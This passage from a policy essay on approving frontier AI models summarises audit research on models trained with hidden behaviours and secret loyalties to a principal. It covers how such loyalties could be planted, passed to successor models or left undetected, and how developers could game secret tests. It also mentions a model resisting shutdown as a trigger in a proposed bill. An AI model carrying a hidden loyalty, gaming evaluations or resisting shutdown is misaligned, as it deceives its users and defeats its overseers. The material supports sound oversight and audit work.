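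Checking a model for secret loyalties may be feasible because every secret loyalty has a principal, the person the model secretly serves, and there are only so many plausible principals. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. An approval body could test for each name, perhaps by comparing a model's answers to the same questions about that person and a similar one. This is a much smaller search than looking for any possible hidden goal, but it helps only if the tests work.

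### How good are the tests?

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for testing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which it doesn't disclose when asked directly. Only one of the 14 is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The others include flattering the user, inventing citations and expressing scepticism about AI regulation.

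The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tools had another AI model write many varied prompts and collect the responses, and the best of these raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or adjust a model's internal activity generally helped less. One of them, meant to make models more honest, cut the rate to 22.3%. Models it was applied to often reported faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

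An internal tool could still make a large difference in a particular case. On one model, the auditor found the scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs using chat alone, but in 14 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words.

A real approval test would be harder in some ways. This auditor had been told that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it never had to clear a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours implanted by a little extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually. But newer models overtook Haiku 4.5 long ago, and a stronger auditor would probably do better.

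Later methods have improved on these results slightly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that made the copies describe those behaviours. With it, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, November 2026) raised a similar add-on's rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points.

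Two of Shenoy's other results are less encouraging for an approval body. One model had 52 odd habits that all served a single hidden aim. The add-on revealed 16 of them but never the aim. An auditor might likewise notice that a model favours certain suppliers without learning who is behind those suppliers. The add-on also did worse when it was built for a model that already had the hidden behaviour. Its descriptions were then correct 8–10% of the time, down from 22–26%. A developer seeking approval submits a finished model, and the approval body may have no clean earlier version for comparison.

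Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested for a suspected behaviour by retraining a small part of a model on obvious examples of it. A model that already had a related hidden behaviour picked up the examples more readily than a clean one did. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the clean original, even without knowledge of what normally triggered the behaviour. An approval body could in principle run the test once for each possible principal. But the researchers had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly, and the pro-Russian model was not among them. Nobody has yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

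Auditors have had the most success finding hidden motives when they could see a model's training data. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor without that data found a hidden motive 12–15% of the time with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, and less than 3% of the time without the tool. Earlier successes on the same test with tools that examine a model's internals had depended on tracing the behaviour to the training data. An approval body that could only chat with a model, as a customer does, could not use most of these methods.

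### What approval would prove

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for approval and 50 of them, or 5%, are disloyal, meaning that they secretly serve someone else against their users' interests. The tests catch 80% of the disloyal models, or 40, and no loyal model fails. The approval body then lists 960 models, of which ten, or about 1%, are disloyal.

In general, if *p* is the share of applicants that are disloyal and *d* is the share of those that the tests catch, the disloyal share of the whitelist is

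p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In the table, *p* stays at 5% and *d* varies. The rates of 22% and 58% are roughly what the AuditBench auditor achieved on the hardest models and with its best tool, respectively.

| Share of disloyal models caught | Disloyal models approved | Disloyal share of the whitelist |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 5% |
| 22% | 39 | 3.9% |
| 58% | 21 | 2.2% |
| 80% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2 | 0.2% |

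Catching 80% cuts the risk to about a fifth, which is well worth having. But the remaining 1% depends on the invented 5%, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure. If only one applicant in 1,000 were disloyal, the share on the whitelist would be about 0.02%.

The assumption that no honest model fails is also generous. If 10% of the 950 honest models failed, the approval body would refuse 95 of them along with the 40 disloyal ones, and about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. The developers of those 95 models would complain, with good reason. The approval body might then make the test more lenient and catch fewer disloyal models.

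To stop anyone from quietly replacing an approved model, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one.

### When two models serve everyone

If all 960 approved models had equal shares of the market, the ten disloyal ones would reach about 1% of users. If only two of the 960 served everyone, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one was disloyal, and in that case at least half the population would be using a disloyal model. The average share of users affected is the same in both cases, as in the earlier exposure example.

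A secret loyalty is more dangerous than an ordinary flaw of the same size because its effects all favour the same person or group. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), point out that congressional offices largely use the same commercial models as the public for work such as background research and first drafts. A model loyal to a president could help write the president's proposals, Congress's analysis of them and a newspaper's summary of both. Someone reading one of these documents might take the other two as independent confirmation.

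Approved models may also help build their successors. The essay on secretly loyal AIs identifies this as the most worrying stage, because a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on without further help from the principal. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a loyalty that the tests miss, every successor inherits it, and the tests keep missing it. After five generations, the chance that a given developer's model is disloyal is about 5%, the same as for an untested applicant at the start.

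A secret loyalty probably wouldn't pass reliably from one model to the next, since later training could erase it and better tests could find it. But if only two developers remained and both used their own models to build the next ones, a government that discovered a loyalty in one developer's model would have only one other supplier. It might have to keep using a model it distrusted while the developer worked out how far back the problem went.

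### Who would look for loyalty to the president?

The Commerce Department's testing office and the NSA have good reason to look for a model's loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state. Dillingham and colleagues argue that both offices have little reason to look for loyalty to the president, because they are part of the executive branch, which the president runs. Every other institution currently in a position to evaluate frontier models for the US government is also part of the executive branch, and outsiders can't check the classified results.

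The executive branch also has unusual leverage over developers, even without a whitelist. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases.

The access that lets officials check a model for a hidden loyalty also gives them a way to influence how it behaves. As with other informal pressure, they might not have to ask for changes. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that a developer might tilt its model to please the people evaluating it.

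FAI's precedent is the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts that officials considered misinformation. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. FAI gives no example of an official asking a company to build a disloyal model, which would go much further than asking it to delete posts.

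The conflict of interest exists even if the president is honest. An agency that never tests models for loyalty to the president will report finding none, whether or not any exists. Elections limit the danger somewhat, because a new president's officials would be eager to expose a model loyal to the previous president, though less eager to expose one loyal to whoever holds the office.

FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, though who should appoint its testers is a separate question. FAI thinks developers might cooperate, because a company that expects outside auditors to find any hidden loyalty can truthfully tell an official that planting one wouldn't work.

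### How hard would it be to get away with it?

Many people at a large developer work on training and testing, and any of them might notice a planted loyalty or talk about it. According to the essay on secretly loyal AIs, one researcher probably couldn't plant one without substantial help from AI. As AI takes over more of the research, it could replace some of the human accomplices an insider would otherwise need. But the insider would still have to tell the AI what to do, presumably in ordinary language, and the developer could record and check those requests.

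This is more reassuring about a rogue engineer than about a chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. One of their precedents is Volkswagen, which for years sold diesel cars rigged to pass official emissions tests.

Inspectors could also examine records of where the training data came from, who changed it and who approved each version of the model. These might reveal a loyalty that questioning had missed, as well as the person responsible. The developer could then remove that person and train the model again. But training data can run to trillions of words and word fragments, far too many for anyone to read. Saving every step of training would take enormous storage, and auditors generally can't repeat a training run exactly to check that it produces the same model.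 Records are therefore probably most useful once somebody has a suspicion. The developer's executives should not be able to alter them.

The most promising check is to have models from different companies review one another's work. These models share many ordinary mistakes, but one person or group is unlikely to have planted a secret loyalty in every company's models. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy from several developers. If one model keeps recommending a contractor that two others rank fourth, the disagreement should be investigated.

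This check fails if one principal can influence every developer, and a president who controlled the whitelist might come close. It also fails if one developer gets so far ahead that no rival can follow its model's work, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers more likely than not. Even if neither happens, a short whitelist weakens the check. When two approved models disagree, an investigator learns that something may be wrong but not which model to suspect. A third model could help show which. It wouldn't have to be on general sale, because the approval body could keep some unlisted models, including open-weight ones, just to check the listed models' work.

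## What would make the approval body independent and its decisions open to challenge?

An approval body with its own funding and experts would depend less on developers, but a president could still put pressure on it. Protecting its members from dismissal would reduce that pressure, though they would still need the experts to understand the models. Published reasons and a right of appeal would limit the influence of both developers and the president by helping outsiders find and correct bad decisions.

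### Who can dismiss the officials?

For most of the past century, Congress protected some American regulators from politicians by giving them fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, and told Slaughter that keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

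The Court held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. An approval body would clearly be doing this if it refused to list Heron, the imaginary start-up's model. Congress could still give the body's members fixed terms, but the president could probably dismiss them early.

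On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the majority relied on the history of the country's earliest national banks, which had also operated independently of the president. Congress would struggle to find a similar tradition for approving software.

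Congress can still require Senate consent for appointments, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for a decision. Suppose three of a board's five members belong to the president's party, and a refusal needs four votes. The president's party couldn't punish a developer by refusing its model without persuading at least one other member. But Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC, and a president who did the same here would leave too few members to refuse anything. If approvals also needed four votes, the board couldn't add models to the whitelist, and incumbents would keep selling their listed models while newcomers waited. Applying the four-vote rule only to refusals and removals would avoid this, but a depleted board couldn't remove a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act.

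The Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints. Congress could therefore try to protect the career testers below the board from dismissal, and require the board to publish their findings alongside its decision. The board could still overrule its experts, as FAA managers did at Boeing's request, but it would have to do so in public.

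If the approval body's members lose their protection from dismissal, the risk of political misuse grows more than the risk of capture. The SEC was an independent commission, but its independence did not open its list of bond raters to new firms.

### A new public agency or a private body?

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2 December 2026) proposes that Congress create a new expert agency. It compares American technology policy to software that engineers have patched too many times. The use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable is one such patch, because officials applied a law written for other purposes. The new agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft.

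This wide remit could reduce the risk of capture. An agency that also dealt with app stores, data brokers and cloud companies would hear from firms with conflicting interests, and would have a duty to notice if its safety rules were driving out small developers. But Google and Microsoft operate in several of these markets, so the agency would still deal repeatedly with the same companies. Under the *Slaughter* ruling, the president could probably also dismiss a new agency's leaders if the agency made binding rules or took companies to court.

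A private AI body with the power to keep models off the market would probably still need a government supervisor, whom the president could dismiss. Demis Hassabis wants a private body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws Congress passed, under SEC supervision, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision.

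### Money, experts and computers

A company that can withhold an approval body's funding can threaten it without saying so. A compulsory levy would prevent this. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on OpenAI and Anthropic alone would raise about $105 million a year at their August 2026 revenue, roughly what Khan expected the Commerce Department's testing office to receive. A start-up with $60 million in annual revenue would pay $60,000, far less than the $10 million fee in the earlier example.

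If the approval body were funded by a levy on revenue from approved models, it would lose money whenever it removed a large company's model. Basing the levy on several past years of revenue would soften this effect. The levy should also be permanent, to avoid the repeated negotiations with industry that come with the FDA's drug fees. Even permanent funding doesn't help if the agency's head refuses it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of through annual votes in Congress, and in February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next instalment.

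The approval body's funding would also have to pay for expertise that is mostly in private companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Even METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets early access and computing credits from the developers whose models it tests. Hatheway proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, that would test models and publish the results. The contrast between the FDA, which can check drug companies' evidence for itself, and the FAA, which relied on Boeing's staff, supports the general idea of having expertise independent of industry.

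Limits on moving to industry are meant to stop officials from going easy on a future employer. A two-year ban would outlast the commercial life of most models an official had judged. A developer would then have to reward a favour long after it had stopped earning money from it, and the official couldn't enforce a promise to do so. The ban would also discourage recruits, since most of the good jobs in the field are with the companies it covers. A narrower rule might deter fewer of them by letting former officials work for a developer immediately, but barring them from contacting the approval body or working on any application they had handled.

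### A seat for public-interest groups

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite were not confident that even the right officials, protected by independence rules, would serve the public. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they proposed "tripartism", which adds a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and company. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court.

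A company that wanted a lenient decision would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If the group became too friendly with the company, another group could compete for its place. In some countries, trade unions already play a similar role in workplace safety, with the advantage that their members face the danger themselves.

In AI, no group is as obvious a representative of the public. A safety group might want Heron delayed, while a consumer group might want it approved because it would lower prices. Incumbents could also fund a friendly group. Tripartism would therefore need several groups with different aims, and each should have to disclose its donors. Even then, much of the evidence about dangerous abilities is too sensitive to share widely.

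The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let state attorneys general, who don't answer to the president, receive safety reports, ask for a review of passages that a developer had blacked out, and sue developers for breaking certain rules. But a state's case would have to stop if the federal government sued over the same violation, so a weak federal settlement could take the place of a strong state case.

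Employees are another source of information that a developer doesn't fully control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, calls it odd that the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but doesn't protect whistleblowers who use it.

### Criteria, reasons and deadlines

Published criteria let a developer prepare properly and make it easier to see when officials hold a rival to a different standard. For years, firms that wanted to join the SEC's list of bond raters had neither advantage.

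Written reasons help courts review government decisions. Judge Rita Lin could check the Pentagon's written case against Anthropic, whereas the unexplained order against Fable left much less to check. Approvals need written reasons as much as refusals do, because a captured approval body might mostly make mistakes in a developer's favour, and the developer won't appeal those.

A log of contacts would show who had tried to influence a decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a Politico report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. American law already requires officials in formal agency hearings to disclose private contacts about the merits of a case. That rule doesn't cover a call to the president about whether to create a regulator, but an approval statute could at least cover calls about a particular model.

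Deadlines stop officials from blocking a model by never deciding on it, although the drug studies suggest that they can also rush reviewers into mistakes. They may not help newcomers much if the approval body still needs longer to understand an unfamiliar company, as in the earlier example, where approval took five months for an incumbent and nine for Heron. Testing Heron at twice the usual rate would produce the same evidence in four and a half months. This would mean paying for more testers, but not lowering the standard. The approval body could also publish average waiting times for first-time and repeat applicants, so that a growing gap would be visible before newcomers ran out of money.

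Secret restrictions need the strictest rules, because companies and the public can't challenge an order they don't know about. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, no matter which law officials use. If publication would be dangerous, officials could still give Congress the full reason and set a date for the restriction to expire unless they justified it again.

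### How to publish a test without giving away the answers

Publishing every question in a test would let developers train their models on the answers. Suppose a model must give acceptable answers to 90% of the questions, and Heron really manages only 85%. If its makers have taught it the answers to a share *f* of the test, it scores

f + (1 − f) × 0.85

Publishing a tenth of the questions as examples would raise Heron's score to 86.5%, which still fails. Publishing a third would raise it to 90%. An approval body can therefore publish the subjects, the pass mark and a small sample without ruining the test.

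Keeping the rest secret is difficult. If the approval body draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, and Heron's makers can see the questions as their servers answer them, they will know half the bank after one attempt. On a second attempt, about half the questions will be familiar, and Heron will score 92.5%. The approval body must either write new questions or run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. Running the model itself is another reason the body needs enough computing power.

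If a test is secret, officials could quietly make it harder for a developer they disliked. To prevent this, the approval body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test before applications open. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the questions, but anyone who later sees the test can check that it hasn't been changed. The approval body could publish the full test after retiring it.

Publishing the questions doesn't work for a test of whether a model can help attack a power grid, since they may remain useful to attackers. Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine these tests and publish their judgement on whether each one measures what officials say it does, and whether every developer faced the same standard. The reviewers should not all depend on the executive branch, which grants most clearances and can revoke them. The Government Accountability Office, which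 audits federal agencies for Congress, could provide some of the reviewers. The public would still have to take a few people's word for the results, so secrecy should cover only the dangerous questions and not other material such as the rules for appeals.

### What the two House bills provide

The two main 2026 bills would let officials restrict a model but would not require developers to get advance approval, so neither would create a whitelist. They are useful here because any whitelist would also need rules for removing a model in an emergency.

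Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan lists it as pending in committee. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | After an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths |
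| Review by the department | A hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; the Secretary must justify the order | A decision within five days of a request; silence counts as refusal |
| Review by a court | Generally only after a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable after a new finding | None |
| Disclosure | Congress gets every order; the public gets final orders, with any redactions explained | Congress gets a report; the company must notify users |

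The FRONTIER Act protects better against orders that remain in force after they are no longer needed. Each order must include the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger has passed. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court sooner, but an order under it could last indefinitely.

The delay before court review under the FRONTIER Act could be expensive. A provisional order can last 45 days and a final order another 90. If the incumbent in the earlier example, whose model earns $600 million over six months, lost all sales, it would lose $150 million over 45 days and $450 million over 135 days. A restriction as short as the 18-day one on Fable could end before a court was allowed to consider it.

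The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. The exception doesn't clearly cover a claim like the one Anthropic won in California, that officials had punished a company for its speech. A court might still hear such a claim early, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

Another clause makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office presents the clause as a limit on every federal official. The clause would strongly limit improvised orders, and its wording might also cover an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. But officials could try to avoid it by citing a different reason, such as a foreign government's access to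 the model. A company that had agreed to an informal request would also still have to sue.

The FRONTIER Act does less to make officials independent. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security and must consult them about emergency orders, but can ignore their advice. The Secretary also chooses who conducts the hearing. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making a formal finding. This rule is sensible, but it gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any methods.

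The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the levels of computing power, revenue and spending at which the rules begin to apply, but not lower them. Incumbents therefore couldn't persuade officials to extend the rules to smaller rivals. But if dangerous models became cheap enough to train that they fell below the thresholds, officials would need a new law to cover them.

### Would a licensing law survive in court?

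A president probably couldn't create a whitelist by executive order. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an earlier version of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, explains that American courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic and political importance. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that some agencies may hold more lawmaking power than Congress can constitutionally give them. A statute that told an approval body to approve "safe" models, without saying more, would be open to that objection. One that defined the dangers, as both House bills do, would be easier to defend.

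The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a less predictable obstacle because the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers software or AI output. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein went to court to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The courts treated source code that people read and discuss as speech, but the appeals court didn't extend this to code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's parameters, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas. The Bernstein ruling isn't binding, so another court could disagree.

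A model's answers look more like speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech, emphasising that people don't write a model's learned code and can't predict in much detail what it will say. This is a good reply to the argument about editorial choice but a weaker one to the argument about the right to receive ideas, because a reader's interest in an answer doesn't depend on whether anyone planned it.

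If courts treat a model as speech, the legality of an approval test would depend partly on whether it singles out particular content. A content-neutral rule has to be substantially related to an important government interest. A rule that singles out particular content has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. A test for bioweapon instructions might count as singling out content, since testers would read the model's answers. Mark and Scher think such a test could still survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. A test of whether a model is politically neutral would be much harder to defend.

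A licensing law would also be a *prior restraint*, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts accept some licensing systems if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Largely the same safeguards protect against capture and political misuse, so a legislature that drops them to save time also risks having the whole law struck down. The arrangements of June 2026 would have done badly on this test, because developers had no published standard and no ordinary way to appeal.

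Requiring the government to justify a refusal is hard to combine with a whitelist, which makes the developer prove that its model is safe. The law could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to supply evidence of safety and the approval body to show in court why that evidence was inadequate. But if judges demanded proof of danger instead of accepting that the evidence of safety was incomplete, the approval body would lose some of the power that Frances Kelsey used to keep thalidomide off the American market.

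### Who can afford to use these rights?

The main practical objection to all this procedure is that it takes time. Mark and Scher themselves worry that ordinary agency rule-making is too slow for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and a later change to a threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A developer could earn most of a frontier model's revenue in that time. Emergency orders can deal with a sudden danger, but if the ordinary rules are always out of date, officials will be tempted to rely on emergency orders for everything.

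Rich companies can also make better use of legal rights than poor ones. Anthropic could afford to sue the government in two courts at once. Suppose Heron would have earned $30 million over six months, but its makers have to appeal against a refusal and win only after four. They have lost $20 million in sales, plus legal fees. An incumbent might lose the same share of one model's revenue, but its other models would keep it in business. American law lets small companies recover legal costs from the government in some cases, but generally only if they have a net worth of at most $7 million and no more than 500 employees. Many AI start-ups would be too valuable to qualify.

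Incumbents could use the safeguards against newcomers. If outside groups can challenge approvals, an incumbent could pay for a challenge to Heron. The law could reduce this risk by letting Heron stay on sale during the challenge unless the challengers produced good evidence of serious danger.

These are reasons to design the safeguards carefully, but informal government also favours rich companies, because a start-up's founder can't expect a private call with the president. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. Even Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that this approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI".

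Small developers would gain most from safeguards that work without a lawsuit. A published pass mark helps Heron's makers before they spend anything on lawyers, and an order that lapses after 90 days protects them even if they can't afford to challenge it. Appeals would still help them, because a case that Anthropic won could limit what officials did to everyone else. But if Congress had to leave something out of the statute to keep decisions fast, cutting a second round of appeals would harm small developers less than cutting the expiry dates.

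## Should approved developers be regulated like public utilities?

Deadlines, published criteria and appeals protect developers from the approval body, but they do little for a hospital or software company that relies on an approved model if the developer doubles the price or cuts off access. American states settled a similar problem with electricity on the principle that when the state limits who may sell an essential service, the companies it allows in owe the public duties in return, such as equal service and fair prices.

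Wisconsin put this bargain into a single law in 1907. According to a history published by the Cato Institute, the state's commission could keep out a new electricity company by refusing it a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", and could set the rates of existing ones. Other states used the law as a model.

A whitelist would restrict entry in much the same way, but wouldn't by itself limit what approved developers charge or whom they refuse to serve. An electricity company typically had no competitor in its area, whereas an approved developer would still compete with the others on the list. The case for utility duties therefore depends on how many developers are on the list. A customer refused by one developer could try six others if seven have approved models, but only one other if two do.

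### Why not leave it to antitrust law?

Two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman, make the fullest argument for applying utility law to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They don't propose a whitelist, because they think the industry is already concentrated enough to need utility rules. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on those below it, so a company that is strong in one can favour its own products in the layer above.

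American antitrust law offers little help to a customer that a supplier refuses to serve. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled on a complaint by internet providers that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale lines, and its own retail customers so little, that they couldn't compete. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at wholesale, and therefore none to treat them as well as it treated its own business. A start-up that lost access to an approved model would probably lose a similar case after years in court.

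Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI changes too fast for rules written in advance. They argue that the models change quickly but the structure of the industry doesn't, and that waiting gives the largest firms time to gain enough political power to block regulation. Two years later, they look mostly right about the structure. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, but both still depend on a few cloud companies. A rule about whom a developer must serve would therefore probably stay useful. The stable structure does little to support fixing prices, though, because costs can still change a great deal.

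### Equal access and the Windsurf case

In April 2025 Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding program, had revenue of about $100 million a year. The program's default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said more directly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting its own coding program, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase never went through.

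*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses the case as its main example and proposes a law against "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among "similarly situated" customers. The law would cover price, speed, reliability and access to new versions, and a developer would have to treat its own applications like everyone else's. A developer also couldn't charge customers for switching to another model, give its affiliates priority when computing power is short, or use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. It would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service, but could still sell faster service at a higher price to anyone willing to pay.

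Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) made the same proposal in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, written for the Brookings Institution in May. They added that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, the leading independent coding program. Cursor lets users choose among many companies' models, but would have a reason to favour xAI's if SpaceX owned it. They noted that Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans this kind of favouritism by large platforms, but that the European Commission had decided not to extend it to generative AI.

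The proposal reached the US Senate in July, when Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, asked Congress to consider an equal-access rule and to require government testing before release, without banning open-weight models. He defended the two requests separately, but together they come close to the utility bargain. Because all three documents share an author, they represent one proposal gaining exposure rather than three independent endorsements.

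Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That isn't certain, because Anthropic's lawyers would have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to an independent one. Anthropic's position was also understandable, since few companies want to supply their main rival, and a rival with generous access could use a model's answers to train its own. Their draft rule has exceptions for fraud, illegal activity, security incidents and foreign adversaries, but none for ordinary competition. Requiring 90 days' notice before ending service would have solved much of Windsurf's immediate problem without forcing Anthropic to serve OpenAI indefinitely.

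Under a whitelist, the draft would need at least two changes. The draft applies to anyone who offers a foundation model, with no minimum size, so Heron's makers would owe the same duties as Google. A start-up can't exclude anyone from the market, and it might survive only by giving one large customer a special deal. The duties should apply only to developers above a certain market share.

The draft would also have to deal with releases that officials limit to chosen customers. It lets a developer refuse service when the law requires it, but the government only informally asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 preview. Under the draft, a security firm left out of that preview could have complained of discrimination, and OpenAI would have had to argue that it was preventing a security incident. This might be useful, since it would give developers a reason to ask officials for a written order.

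### Separating models from applications and clouds

An equal-access rule requires someone to watch how a developer treats its customers. Separation avoids much of this work by keeping the developer from competing with its customers. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in. A railway that didn't sell coal had no reason to delay another company's coal. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation where it is practical, because a regulator can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden business.

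The main separation Ramzanali and Rajan suggest is between cloud computing and everything built on it. They cite an FTC investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve its partner, a big AI developer. A cloud company with no stake in any model would have had less reason to do that. Under a whitelist, separation would also stop the owner of an approved model from denying an applicant the computers it needed to train a competing one.

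Separating models from applications would be much more disruptive. OpenAI would have to sell either ChatGPT or the models behind it, and Anthropic would have to give up Claude Code. Coding programs seem to have paid for much of Anthropic's growth, so a separation rule in 2024 might have protected OpenAI's lead. Running a popular application also helps a developer learn how people misuse its model. Even Ramzanali and Wheeler object only to developers using control of the model against competitors, not to developers building applications.

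Separation doesn't replace equal access, either. A cloud company that owns no models can still charge one developer twice as much as another.

### Making it easier to leave

Telephone customers became more willing to change companies once regulators let them keep their numbers. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest an equivalent for AI, a common interface through which programs would send requests to any developer's model. Customers could then switch models without rewriting their software, though they would still have to test the new model, since two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

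This duty would be especially valuable under a whitelist, because the approval body can remove a model suddenly. When Fable disappeared for 18 days, a company that could redirect its requests to another model might have lost an afternoon's work, while one that had built everything around Fable had to wait for it to return. A common interface also makes it easier for the approval body to withdraw a dangerous model, which it might hesitate to do if thousands of businesses would stop working.

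They also raise the possibility of making competitors train a shared model on data that each keeps on its own computers, so that no company gains an exclusive advantage from having the most users. This could help a newcomer, but it would fit a whitelist badly because the approved models already make too many of the same mistakes, and sharing a model would make them more alike.

### What would a fair price be?

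A company that must serve everyone can still get rid of an unwanted customer by charging an impossible price. Utility regulators have therefore often set prices as well. The traditional method starts from the revenue a company needs to cover its costs and pay its investors a reasonable return:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (permitted return × capital)

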